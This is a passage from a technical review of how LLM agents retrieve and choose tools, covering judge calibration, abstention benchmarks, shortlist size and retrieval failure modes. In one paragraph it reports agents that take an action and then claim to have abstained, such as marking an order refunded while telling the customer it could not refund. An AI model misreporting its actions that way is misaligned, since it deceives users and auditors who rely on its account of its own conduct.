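true rate = (flagged rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
          = (0.12 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 - 1)
          = 0.07 / 0.75
          = about 9.3%
```

In 1,000 choices, about 93 are wrong, and the judge catches 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 right choices, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms. With this judge, the raw flag rate overestimates the true error rate when the true rate is below 20 percent and underestimates it when the true rate is above that.

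Even an excellent judge overstates rare errors. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, compared a judge with the majority vote of three experts on 1,687 grading criteria. It recognised 839 of 867 failures and 799 of 820 passes, or about 97 percent of each. Since roughly half the criteria were failures, the raw failure rate of 51.0 percent was close to the true 51.4 percent. If a judge this accurate checked a shop in which 2 percent of tool choices were wrong, it would flag 4.4 percent, and most of those flags would be false. (Benchek and colleagues' judge reads only the agent's final output, so it couldn't assess a tool choice at all.)

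The corrected rate is also uncertain. If the auditor measured the 80 percent on 50 wrong choices and the 95 percent on 200 right ones, and the judge then rated 2,000 choices, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 percent. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because nearly all the choices are right and a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. Labelling more right choices would therefore narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how many more of each to label. The calibration set doesn't need the same share of wrong choices as the log, so the auditor can collect extra wrong choices for it.

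The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the calibration set as on the log. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a calibration set of easy, conveniently available cases breaks this assumption. Changing the agent's model may also break it, if the new model's mistakes are harder for the judge to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

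When a judge flags nothing, its flagged rate gives almost no information about how many errors there were, and no formula can correct for that. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which reports on judges that evaluate agents handling transactions, found a flagged rate of zero on one set of conversations. It also reports a sensitivity of about 0.2, but that figure refers to patterns of error, while the flags refer to single turns of a conversation, so the two don't belong in the same formula. If the shop's judge flags individual tool choices, the auditor has to measure its sensitivity on individual tool choices too.

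### Whether agents decline when no tool fits

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to abstain, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is doable, and the other differs in a single respect that means the agent shouldn't act, such as a missing detail or two conflicting instructions. In one of the eight categories, the remaining tools can't achieve the goal in any order or with any arguments. For example, the agent might be asked to convert a file when its tools can read the target format but can't write it.

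If the task is to change something, an agent passes the second version only if it makes none of the critical calls and also refuses or asks for clarification. Software checks the calls, and a language model judges the reply. An agent that stops without replying fails. A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero.

Of the eight categories, the 17 models, all available by May 2026, did best on the one where the tools were inadequate. They got an average of 67 percent of those pairs right, ranging from 38.0 percent for GPT-4o to 96.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the doable task in one of these pairs, it always declined the task with inadequate tools. Across all eight categories, the average was 45.7 percent and the best model reached 59.5 percent. Small differences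 between models mean little, because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model ran them once.

Across all categories, agents abstained properly in 59.9 percent of the tasks that called for abstaining. In 19.7 percent they took the critical action without objecting, and in 17.8 percent they didn't take it but didn't clearly decline either. In the remaining 2.6 percent they took the action but claimed to have abstained. For example, the shop's assistant might mark the order as refunded and then tell the customer that it couldn't process refunds. An auditor who read only the conversation would count that as a correct refusal, so the software has to check the tool calls as well.

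In AgentAbstain the tools stay fixed throughout a task, so an agent can see from the start that none of them is suitable. When a search supplies the shortlist, a tool missing from it may still be in the catalogue, so the agent should usually search again before giving up. The shop therefore can't use Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.7 percent to estimate how often its assistant, searching a catalogue of 1,200 tools, would give up too early or settle for `update_order_status`.

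## How retrieving a shortlist changes the errors

If the shop showed its assistant all 1,200 tools, `issue_refund` would always be included, but the model would have to tell it apart from every other tool that deals with refunds, orders or payments, and would sometimes pick the wrong one. A search that returns five tools makes the choice easier by leaving out most of those other tools. But it may also leave out `issue_refund`, and the model may then have no sign that such a tool exists. A shortlist therefore replaces some selection errors with retrieval misses, which can make the agent better or worse overall.

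### Confusion in a full catalogue

Models choose tools less accurately from longer lists. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) put every tool's definition in the prompt and measured how often the model picked the right tool. On one public tool collection, accuracy fell from 92.4 percent with 15 tools to 78.2 percent with 640, lower than with any retrieval method tested. On Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the definitions no longer fit in the context window at 752 tools.

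*Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) tested Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, with catalogues of up to 7,278 tools, using 100 requests from ToolRet, a benchmark for tool retrieval. With the whole catalogue in the prompt, the model picked a right tool for 85 percent of requests when there were 10 tools and for 12 percent when there were 7,278. When BM25 first narrowed the catalogue to 15 candidates, the figure fell only from 81 to 39 percent over the same range. Including the whole catalogue worked better below about 500 tools, while retrieving a shortlist worked better above that. The crossover will be at a different size for a model with a larger context window.

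Confusion caused only part of the fall to 12 percent. The prompt was limited to 480,000 characters, and the software cut the alphabetical list of tools to fit. With the full catalogue, it silently dropped 4,023 of the 7,278 tools. Retrieval misses can therefore also occur when an agent is supposed to see every tool.

In the searching design, when BM25 found a correct tool, the model ranked one first 70 to 87 percent of the time, regardless of catalogue size. In the largest catalogues, about 70 percent of failures happened because none of the 15 candidates was a correct tool.

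### Multiplying the chances

When an agent has to search for its tools, a task succeeds only if four things happen in turn:

```
P(success) = P(a search runs)
           x P(right tool surfaced, if a search runs)
           x P(right tool chosen, if surfaced)
           x P(arguments right, if chosen)
```

An invented example has 1,000 tasks and chances of 0.95, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.97. In the example's comparison case, a model sees all the tools, picks the right one with a chance of 0.80 and gets the arguments right as often as before.

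| Outcome | With a shortlist | With all tools shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search ran | 50 | 0 |
| Search ran but missed the right tool | 114 | 0 |
| Model chose the wrong tool | 59 | 200 |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | 23 | 24 |
| Success | 754 | 776 |

The shortlist cuts wrong choices by 70 percent, yet 22 fewer tasks succeed because it omits the right tool in 164 tasks. A developer who measured only how often the model chooses correctly when the right tool is available would report a rise from 80 to 93 percent and think the agent had improved.

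The shortlist breaks even if the right tool is on it in 86 percent of tasks (0.80 divided by 0.93). In this example, the right tool is on it in 83.6 percent. If the model searched every time, that figure would be 88 percent and 794 tasks would succeed, so the shop could make searching worthwhile without improving the search software.

The calculation assumes that each task needs exactly one tool, that no other tool could do the job, and that the tool can reach the shortlist only through a search. If there are equivalent tools, the second factor should be the chance that at least one of them was retrieved. If the model can search again after a poor result, the auditor should look at what had been retrieved by the time the model chose.

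Results are worse than the formula suggests for tasks that need several tools. *Toollery* (Tian and Guan, 2026) tested retrieval on 3,396 requests to an in-car assistant with 220 tools. Half the requests needed two tools and half needed three. BM25 put 54.5 percent of the needed tools in the top ten, but it found every needed tool for only 22.4 percent of requests, which is close to the rate expected if it missed each tool independently.

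The multiplication is exact only if the auditor measures each chance on the tasks that reached that stage. It can mislead if the retrieval rate comes from one test and the choice rate from another. On the full set of 7,961 requests, Sorathiya and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding search and raised the share of right tools that appeared among the 15 candidates from 54.9 to 62.5 percent. If the model had kept choosing as well as before, overall accuracy would have risen from 38.8 to about 44 percent, but it reached only 39.7. They attribute the small gain to the model's accuracy on retrieved tools staying flat, but flat accuracy would have produced the larger gain. More likely, the extra tools were retrieved mainly for requests on which the model was also prone to choose wrongly.

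### Accuracy with and without search

An early and often cited result in favour of shortlists comes from *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), which measured how often the model qwen-max-0125 selected the right MCP server for web-search tasks. The rate was 13.62 percent when the model saw every server's description, 18.20 percent after keyword filtering, and 43.13 percent when an embedding search chose the server for it.

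In that last setup the model saw only the top-ranked server, so it could not confuse that server with another. Most of the remaining 57 percent of failures were presumably retrieval misses. The comparison is also weak evidence about large catalogues. The prompt with every description averaged only 2,134 tokens, about the length of two full tool definitions in Anthropic's five-server example, so the servers must have been few or their descriptions very short. A separate stress test varied the number of servers up to 11,100 and found mostly failures beyond about the hundredth position. But the paper presents it first as a test of a model that sees every description and later as a test of retrieval, so it is unclear which kind of error the test measured.

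In late 2025, Anthropic reported higher accuracies from internal tests of its tool search. Claude Opus 4 rose from 49 to 74 percent with the search switched on, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many tasks or tools the tests had, which search method they used, what counted as accurate, or how the errors break down. The 11.9 percent that Opus 4.5 still got wrong could come mostly from choosing the wrong tool, failing to find the right one, or passing bad arguments, and each would need a different fix.

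OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, describes a test on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark with 36 real MCP servers. GPT-5.4 used 47 percent fewer tokens with tool search than with every function in its context, "while achieving the same accuracy". OpenAI doesn't give that accuracy. It lists 67.2 percent for GPT-5.4 on MCP Atlas elsewhere on the page, but doesn't say which setup produced it. If the accuracy on the 250 tasks was close to that, each measurement is uncertain by about six percentage points, so a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. One kind of error can also replace the other with little change in the total, as in the invented example, where the totals differ by only 22 tasks in 1,000.

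MCP Atlas is also fairly small, with 220 tools. GPT-5.4 is still given a lightweight list of the deferred tools, whereas Claude is at first given no information about them and is more likely to miss that a tool exists.

The gain from searching was 25 points for Opus 4, 8.6 for Opus 4.5 and nothing for GPT-5.4. Stronger models may gain less from a shortlist because long lists confuse them less, but the tests differ too much to establish a trend, and both companies have since released stronger models. A newer comparison by Tian and Guan doesn't settle the question because it used a different model for each design. On 457 tools, DeepSeek V3.2 was 77.0 percent accurate with all of them shown, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 83.4 percent accurate with ten retrieved by ordinary search. Some or all of the improvement may be due to the model. A company that wants to know whether searching helps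 its own agent has to run both designs with the same model, tasks and catalogue.

### What agents find and what they call

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded which tools agents found in a catalogue of 511 and which ones they called. The 258 scenarios simulate conversations in which a user sends images and asks the agent to do something with them, such as put pictured products in a shopping cart. The agent starts with a keyword search and adds the tools it finds to its list. Each scenario has a reference solution. Surfaced recall is the share of that solution's tools that the agent found, and invoked recall is the share it called. Dividing invoked recall by surfaced recall gives a rough estimate of how often an agent used a needed tool once it had found it.

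| Model | Surfaced recall | Invoked recall | Called, of those surfaced | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 87.9% | 81.0% | 92% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 80.6% | 93% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 96% | 41.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 80.0% | 72.9% | 91% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 77.6% | 71.5% | 92% | 35.3% |
| GLM 4.6V | 70.4% | 66.9% | 95% | 19.0% |

The models differ much more in how many of the needed tools they find than in how many of those they call. GLM 4.6V missed 30 percent of the needed tools but called nearly all of the ones it found, so better search would probably help it more than better instructions for choosing. All six models used the same search software, so the differences in surfaced recall come from when and how they searched.

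However, finding the tools wasn't enough to pass a scenario. Opus and Sonnet had almost the same recall on both measures, yet Opus's pass rate was 15 percentage points higher. About half of the strongest models' failures came from misreading an image in an otherwise correct sequence of steps. Ma and colleagues also warn that the reference solution may be only one of several valid ones.

The agent's tool list in this benchmark has a limited length, and the software drops the least recently used tools to make room. A tool that the search returned early in a conversation may be gone when the agent needs it. An auditor who treats every tool the search ever returned as available would record a selection error when the model could no longer choose the tool.

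### The cost of having to search

Another way to measure the effect of retrieval is to compare it with an oracle run, in which someone puts the correct tools on the shortlist by hand. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company whose services offer more than 18,000 tools, most of them for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Six models attempted 175 office and programming tasks, once with an embedding search and once with a small set of tools that a person had judged sufficient for the task.

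| Model | Needed tools found by searching | Tasks completed with search | Tasks completed in oracle runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| o3 | 53.1% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.0% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.7% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.9% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.8% | 22.9% | 38.9% |

GPT-5-mini lost 28 tasks by having to search, Opus 4.1 lost 15, and GPT-5 lost only four, even though GPT-5 found fewer of the hand-picked tools than Opus 4.1. If every one of those tools was essential, multiplying the chances of success at each step can't explain this result. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues point out that an agent could sometimes manage without some of the tools, and that GPT-5 kept trying new queries and other solutions. Recall against a fixed set of tools is therefore a poor substitute for measuring completed tasks. Every model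 failed more than half of the tasks in the oracle runs, so most failures had causes other than the search.

Retrieval found more of the needed tools when the model wrote its own queries. When the task description was the query, the top 20 results contained only 16.2 percent of the needed tools. A description such as "fix a broken app" has few words or ideas in common with a tool called `list_managed_identities`. GPT-4.1, writing its own queries step by step, found 44.9 percent of the needed tools while retrieving 13.5 tools on average.

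The oracle runs removed the risk of a missing tool, as well as the similar tools a search brings up and the text it adds to the context. To find out which of these mattered, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues read the 24 runs in which GPT-4.1 failed with search on a task it had completed with the hand-picked tools.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent had the correct tools but didn't follow the instructions in detail | 12 |
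| Agent used wrong tools and departed from the instructions | 8 |
| Agent didn't find the tools, said so and stopped | 3 |
| Other | 1 |

Between three and eleven of the 24 failures could be retrieval misses. Three are listed as missing tools, but that row includes only runs in which the agent noticed the problem. The eight runs listed as wrong tools may include more. In some of them, the agent had to send a direct message, first found a tool for posting to a channel, and posted there instead. If the search had not yet returned the direct-message tool, this was a retrieval miss by the definition used here.

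The 12 runs with the correct tools are also weaker evidence than they seem. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspect that the longer context made GPT-4.1 worse at following instructions. But GPT-4.1 completed 63 tasks in the oracle runs and 48 with search, a difference of 15. If it failed 24 tasks only with search, it must have completed nine others only with search. Chance probably explains most of those nine, and may explain a similar number of the 24. Repeating each run several times would have separated the effect of search from chance.

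### Why a log hides a missing tool

A reviewer who knows the shop can spot a wrong call from the tool's name in the log, because `update_order_status` is an odd way to pay a refund. When a search misses the right tool, the log doesn't name that tool. It contains only a search that ran without error, a list of related tools and a call to the most suitable of them, often with a sensible reason. A reviewer who compares the call with the shortlist will find nothing wrong. In the invented example, that reviewer would catch the 59 wrong choices but overlook the 164 tasks in which the model never saw the right tool, including 50 with no search to examine.

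An auditor also can't count on the agent to report that it is missing a tool. One of the harder tasks in *TheMCPCompany* was to repair a web app that was stuck on "Loading list items". The app expected a different version of the database interface from the one the database was set to use, and its logs contained the exact error message. GPT-5 never found the tool for reading those logs. Without evidence, it assumed that the problem was with permissions and passwords, and it kept changing those settings until its budget ran out. An auditor reading the record of the run would see an agent working on a wrong diagnosis and might blame its reasoning, although the failure started with the missing log-reading tool, which the record never mentions.

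Agents can struggle to recognise a dead end even when they get an error message, and a tool that the search misses returns no message. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions that they had to answer by searching 4,450 functions. In one experiment, every function that could solve the question returned a clear message that it was unavailable. The models differed markedly in whether they recognised that no solution was left, and some continued until they ran out of turns.

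An auditor can look for missing tools by comparing the number of calls that should have happened with the number that did. If 300 customers who asked for a refund last month were entitled to one, and `issue_refund` ran 210 times, then 90 refunds are unaccounted for. The auditor can then check whether `issue_refund` was on the shortlist in each of those 90 conversations.

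## Testing the retrieval step and the ways it fails

An auditor can test how well the search software works by sending it a few hundred requests with known answers and checking where the right tools rank. The auditor can do this before any refunds go missing, without running the agent or moving money.

### Test requests and measures

Each test case pairs a query with the tools it should retrieve. The best queries come from the shop's own log, because people who write queries while looking at the tool definitions borrow words from them, which makes the search look better than it is. The auditor should test with the kind of query the search normally receives, whether that is a customer's message passed on by the harness or a query written by the model.

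The needed tools are the ones in the reference answer, except for pinned tools, which the search doesn't have to find. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, excluded six account tools that the tested agents always receive. Equivalent tools count as one need, and any of them meets it.

In an invented test of three requests, the shop's search returns five tools for each.

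| Request | Ranks of the needed tools | Any found? | Share found | All found? | 1 / best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| "Refund me and send a receipt" | 9, 2 | Yes | 1/2 | No | 1/2 |
| "Deliver on Friday, to my office" | 1, 3, 7 | Yes | 2/3 | No | 1 |
| Average | | 100% | 72% | 33% | 0.83 |

The column averages are four common measures. The hit rate is the share of requests for which the search found at least one needed tool. Recall@5 is the average share of needed tools among the first five results. Completeness@5 is the share of requests for which all the needed tools are among those five. The last column's average is the mean reciprocal rank, which *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant tool. This search has a perfect hit rate, but two of the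 three customers would not get everything they asked for.

Completeness falls quickly as requests need more tools. If a search finds each needed tool 88 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the tools for a three-tool request about 68 percent of the time (0.88³). To find all the tools for 90 percent of three-tool requests, it would have to find each tool about 96.5 percent of the time.

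Real misses are not always independent. Zhang tested a trained retriever called COLT on 345 requests from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, where the median request needs six tools. COLT put 70 percent of the needed tools in its top 16. If misses were independent, about 12 percent of six-tool requests would get a full set, but COLT retrieved the full set for 33 percent of all requests. Some of the gap arises because requests need different numbers of tools, and the rest suggests that misses cluster on hard requests. The auditor should therefore count complete sets directly instead of calculating them from recall.

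Zhang also used 60 AppWorld tasks to test whether complete retrieval helps an agent succeed. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which COLT retrieved every needed tool, but on only 2 of the 39 for which COLT missed at least one. In oracle runs of the same 39 tasks, it succeeded on 26. So the agent would probably have failed about a third of the 39 anyway, and the missing tools explain most of the other failures.

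The test should also include requests that no tool can serve, and these too need to be scored separately. With 200 requests, a hit rate of 88 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a small improvement from luck.

### ToolRet

ToolRet, which supplied the requests for the Nova Micro experiment, is a large public test of this kind. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, built it from more than 30 existing datasets for tool-using models. They grouped similar requests within each dataset and drew one from each group, to avoid thousands of near-copies. They then merged the tools into a single catalogue of 43,215, of which about 37,000 are web services and the rest are code functions and applications described in free text. ToolRet has 7,615 requests, and the correct answer to each is the set of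 tools that its original dataset lists for it.

The table gives completeness@10 for three search methods, averaged over the three kinds of tool. NV-Embed-v1 is a large embedding model, and the reranker reorders its results.

| Method | Request only | Request plus instruction | Request only, smaller catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.2% | 39.0% | 52.4% |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 32.1% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
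| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 34.1% | 48.9% | 66.5% |

Given only the request, no method retrieved all the tools needed in more than about a third of cases. ColBERT, which does well at document search, scored 18.7 percent, lower than BM25. Shi and colleagues offer two reasons: requests share few words with tool definitions, and these models had not been trained to find tools.

The second column uses instructions such as "retrieve tools that process audio inputs to produce accurate textual transcriptions". GPT-4o wrote them after being shown the correct tools and prompted to hint at their characteristics. A deployed search doesn't have instructions written with that knowledge, so the first column is a better guide to how retrieval will perform in a harness that passes on the user's message. BM25, which depends on exact words, gained more from the instructions than the other two methods.

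In the third column, each search covered only the tools from the request's own dataset. Scores roughly doubled, partly because the search had fewer tools to choose from. But the merged catalogue also contains tools from other datasets that could do the same job, and the benchmark counts them as wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that small differences between such tools usually make one the best match. That may often be true, but whoever chose the answers for one dataset did not compare them with the tools in the others, so the figures in the first column are probably too low.

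To test how retrieval affects agents, Shi and colleagues took tasks from ToolBench, one of the source datasets, and gave agents ten tools retrieved from the full catalogue instead of the tools ToolBench's annotators had picked. In the table, "Trained retrieval" means the same embedding model, bge-large, after training on about 200,000 tool-retrieval examples.

| GPT-3.5's pass rate | Annotated tools | Ordinary retrieval | Trained retrieval |
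|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, part 1 | 62.0% | 50.6% | 59.5% |
| ToolBench, part 2 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| ToolBench, part 3 | 67.4% | 56.9% | 59.2% |

GPT-3.5 scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower with retrieval, and training recovered much of that loss in the first two parts. But finding the listed tools is only loosely related to passing. In part 2, ordinary retrieval scored just 9.5 out of 100 on a measure of how near the top it ranked the listed tools, yet GPT-3.5 still passed almost half the tasks. Many of those passes must have come from unlisted tools or lenient marking. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current agent might search again where GPT-3.5 gave up.

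Relying on ToolRet's average can also lead a company to pick the wrong search method, because more than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool. Zhang grouped the requests by the number of tools needed and, for each request, searched only the tools in that request's dataset.

| Completeness@10 | 1 tool | 2 tools | 3 tools | 4 or more | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base, a general embedding model | 67.2% | 42.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 50.7% |
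| COLT's first stage, trained on tool data | 64.2% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 52.3% |

The general model and COLT look nearly equal overall. The general model would be slightly better for an agent that mostly answers single-tool requests, but COLT would be clearly better for one whose requests need two or three tools.

### Foundry's search and more natural requests

In 2026 Microsoft tested Foundry's tool search on ToolRet, without the instructions. Recall@10 was 46.0 percent for web services, 39.6 percent for code functions and 41.4 percent for applications. Microsoft compared these results with published figures for BM25 (24.6, 28.2 and 32.4 percent) and the reranker (45.9, 38.2 and 49.4 percent). Foundry scored about the same as the reranker for web services and code functions, but 8 points lower for applications. Because Foundry matches words, it doesn't need the reranker's expensive hardware.

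Even so, more than half of the needed tools were missing from the top ten, and Foundry returns only five by default. Microsoft doesn't report completeness, which would be even lower for requests that need several tools. But few companies have 43,000 tools, and in Foundry the model writes its own query and can search again. The figures are useful for comparing search methods, but not for predicting how often an agent in Foundry will miss a tool.

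Few benchmarks include the vague or clumsy requests that real users make. Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) tried to create such requests in *HumanMCP*, which covers about 2,800 tools on 308 MCP servers. GPT-4o-mini wrote requests for each tool in the style of five kinds of user, from a novice who only describes a problem to an expert who names the tool. GPT-4o then rejected requests that didn't fit the tool, didn't suit the kind of user or sounded unnatural.

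Their retrieval test used 2,000 tools and one correct tool per request. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose from the ten tools that each search returned.

| Search | Correct tool in the top ten | Gemini chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.1% | 59% |
| TF-IDF, a simpler word-matching formula | 75.2% | 68% |
| MiniLM embeddings | 87.6% | 76% |
| None (all 2,000 tools shown) | | 65% |

Gemini did worse with BM25 than with no search. Embeddings helped most, presumably because novices seldom use the words in a tool's definition. The gap between BM25 and TF-IDF is harder to explain, since both match words. It may come from details like how the software splits tool names, which an auditor should check before attributing the gap to the formula.

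These requests are still cleaner than real ones. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that typos, fragments and mixed languages are underrepresented. The generator also wrote the requests from the tool definitions, and one of the five user types names the tool. Laddha and colleagues don't report hit rates by user type, so the rate for novices could be much lower than the overall 87.6 percent.

### How long the shortlist should be

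A longer shortlist can only raise recall. At the extreme, a search that returns the whole catalogue has perfect recall and has selected nothing. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing a search with a random draw of the same length. Their measure, Bits-over-Random, is

```
bits   = log2(observed success rate / chance success rate)

chance = 1 - C(N - R, k) / C(N, k)
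```

where N is the number of tools in the catalogue, R the number that would count as a success, k the length of the shortlist, and C(a, b) the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a random draw misses all R tools. If only one tool is right, chance is simply k/N. Each bit means that the search does twice as well relative to chance, and zero bits means that it does no better than a random draw.

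Suppose the shop tests requests that each have one right tool among its 1,200.

| Shortlist | Search finds the tool | Random draw finds it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.08% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 4.2% | 4.5 |
| 600 | 99% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The fourth row could be reported as "99 percent recall", but the search there has only halved the catalogue, and the model still has to choose among 600 tools. Once the success rate levels off, each doubling of the shortlist loses about one bit.

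The paper takes its title from a test on 11,314 newsgroup posts, in which any post from the right newsgroup counted as relevant. Two search methods found at least one relevant post in their top 100 more than 99 percent of the time. A random draw of 100 posts would do the same, because about 572 posts were relevant to each query. As a rule of thumb, a random draw finds at least one relevant item 95 to 99 percent of the time when k × R / N reaches 3 to 5, where k is the number of items retrieved, R is the number of relevant items, and N is the total number of items.

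Repantis and colleagues apply this to an agent with 58 tools, four of them relevant to a task. A perfect search scores 1.7 bits with five tools on the shortlist, 0.28 with 20, and zero with all 58. But they count a shortlist as a success if it includes any one of the four tools, which is appropriate only if the four are interchangeable. If the task needs all four, a random draw of 20 tools includes them only about 1.1 percent of the time, and a perfect search scores about 6.5 bits. An auditor has to decide which case applies before concluding that a search does no better than a random draw.

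The measure doesn't show which shortlist length is best either. In the shop's table it is highest for a shortlist of one, which misses the right tool in 40 percent of requests. It also doesn't reflect how well the model then chooses from the shortlist.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, turned the measure into a reward for a small program that sets the length of the list for each request. The program goes down the ranking one tool at a time and uses the scores to choose when to stop. If the list includes the right tool, a shorter list gets a higher reward. The test used 120 requests and 370 functions ranked by BM25, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one function from each list.

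| Shortlist | Right tool on it | Claude picked it, if there | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The rise from 87.1 to 93.1 percent compares different requests, so it is weaker evidence for variable lists than it appears. The short lists contained the right tool mainly when BM25 had ranked it first, and those requests were easier. For the 23 requests where BM25 ranked the right tool second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 76.8 percent of the time when the variable list contained that tool, against 60.9 percent with the fixed list of five. But the variable list contained the right tool for only 62.3 percent of those requests, so its overall success rate was about 48 percent, against 61 percent for the fixed list. Over all 120 requests, the fixed list produced about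 two more correct choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a test with a weak search, the program learned to show about 81 of 100 candidates. These included the right tool 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a random draw of 81. A shortlist of fixed length would not have revealed how little the search's scores helped.

For the shop, the auditor can run the search test once and get the success rate at every list length, because only the cutoff changes. The auditor can then have the model choose from lists of, say, 5, 10 and 20 tools, and use the length with the highest overall success rate.

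### Eight ways a search misses a tool

The record of each choice usually contains a sign of why the search failed.

| Failure | Cause | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | The definition lacks the words that users choose | The right tool ranks low and shares no words with the query |
| Generic or near-duplicate definitions | Many tools match about equally well | Scores are close together, and similar tools fill the shortlist |
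| Need that appears midway | Nobody searched again after the first step | One early search, then a call that lacks an identifier |
| Query too broad or too narrow | One query covers several needs, or fixes on the wrong operation | Mixed results with one need unmet, or high scores that all belong to one kind of tool |
| Case-sensitive pattern | Pattern and definition differ in capital letters | Few or no results, but more when the auditor ignores case |
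| Cap on results | The right tool ranks just below the cutoff | The list is exactly as long as the cap allows |
| Stale index | Nobody rebuilt the index after a change | The right tool is missing at every rank |
| No signal that nothing fits | A ranking always has a top five | A full list of unsuitable tools and a status of "success" |

Several of these can combine in one miss, as the narrow query and the cap of five results did in the failed refund.

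Microsoft traced Foundry's misses on ToolRet largely to the tool definitions. Some described how a tool worked instead of what a user would ask for, and others relied on words such as "get", "create", "manage" and "REST API". To check whether wording caused a miss, the auditor can search again using words from the right tool's definition. If the tool then ranks first, the index works and the original query used different words from the definition.

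Near-duplicates harm retrieval more than a large number of unrelated tools. *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* (2026) tested an embedding search that picked ten tools for each of 100 requests, all of which needed at least four. Recall was 0.890 when the needed tools were mixed with 50 random ones, but 0.597 when they were mixed with the 50 most similar ones. The comparison may overstate the difference, because the method description doesn't make clear whether 50 similar tools were added in total or for each needed tool, which would have made the catalogue several times larger. An outsider can also create a near-duplicate on purpose, and the ranking alone won't show whether it was deliberate.

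A request often names only the last step of a task. A customer who asks for a refund doesn't mention that the agent must first look up a payment number. Zhang tested AnyTool, a system in which a language model works through the catalogue group by group, on the AppWorld requests. AnyTool retrieved an incomplete set of tools in 241 cases. In 162 of them, the main cause was that it found the tool the request named but not the tools that supply that tool's inputs. A test that sends each customer's message once can't show whether the agent would have searched again, so the auditor should add queries from later steps of recorded runs.

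Splitting a broad request into steps improves the search. In the test with 50 similar tools, *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* reports that recall rose from 0.597 to 0.699 when a model split the request, and to 0.743 when the model could also see some related tools while splitting it. Part of the gain came from longer lists, since each step added five results. Splitting seems to do little harm to simple requests. On ToolRet, Zhang's splitter broke up 76 percent of the requests that needed only one tool, and completeness hardly changed.

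To test whether capitalization caused Anthropic's regular-expression search to miss a tool, the auditor can rerun the recorded pattern with `(?i)` at the start, which makes it ignore case. If the rerun returns new tools, the original search missed them because of capitalization.

An auditor can judge whether a cap is too tight by checking where the missed tools ranked. On AppWorld, 58 percent of the tools that COLT left out of its top 16 ranked between 17 and 50, so a longer list would have recovered many of them. Other methods in Zhang's comparison mostly missed the tool the request named. A longer list helps little when the right tool ranks in the hundreds.

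**Stale indexes.** A new, unindexed tool produces no error, so the auditor finds it only by comparing the index with the catalogue. A removed tool is easier to notice. If an organization uses its own search with Claude and the search returns a tool that is no longer in the request, Anthropic's servers reject the request with an error about a missing definition. A run of these errors suggests that the index is out of date and may lack new tools as well.

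### A search that can refuse

Pattern matching can return nothing, but BM25 and embedding searches normally fill the shortlist even when the matches are poor. The obvious remedy is to let the search report that it found nothing suitable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, October 2026) tested how agents respond to such a message, but in searches for documents, not tools.

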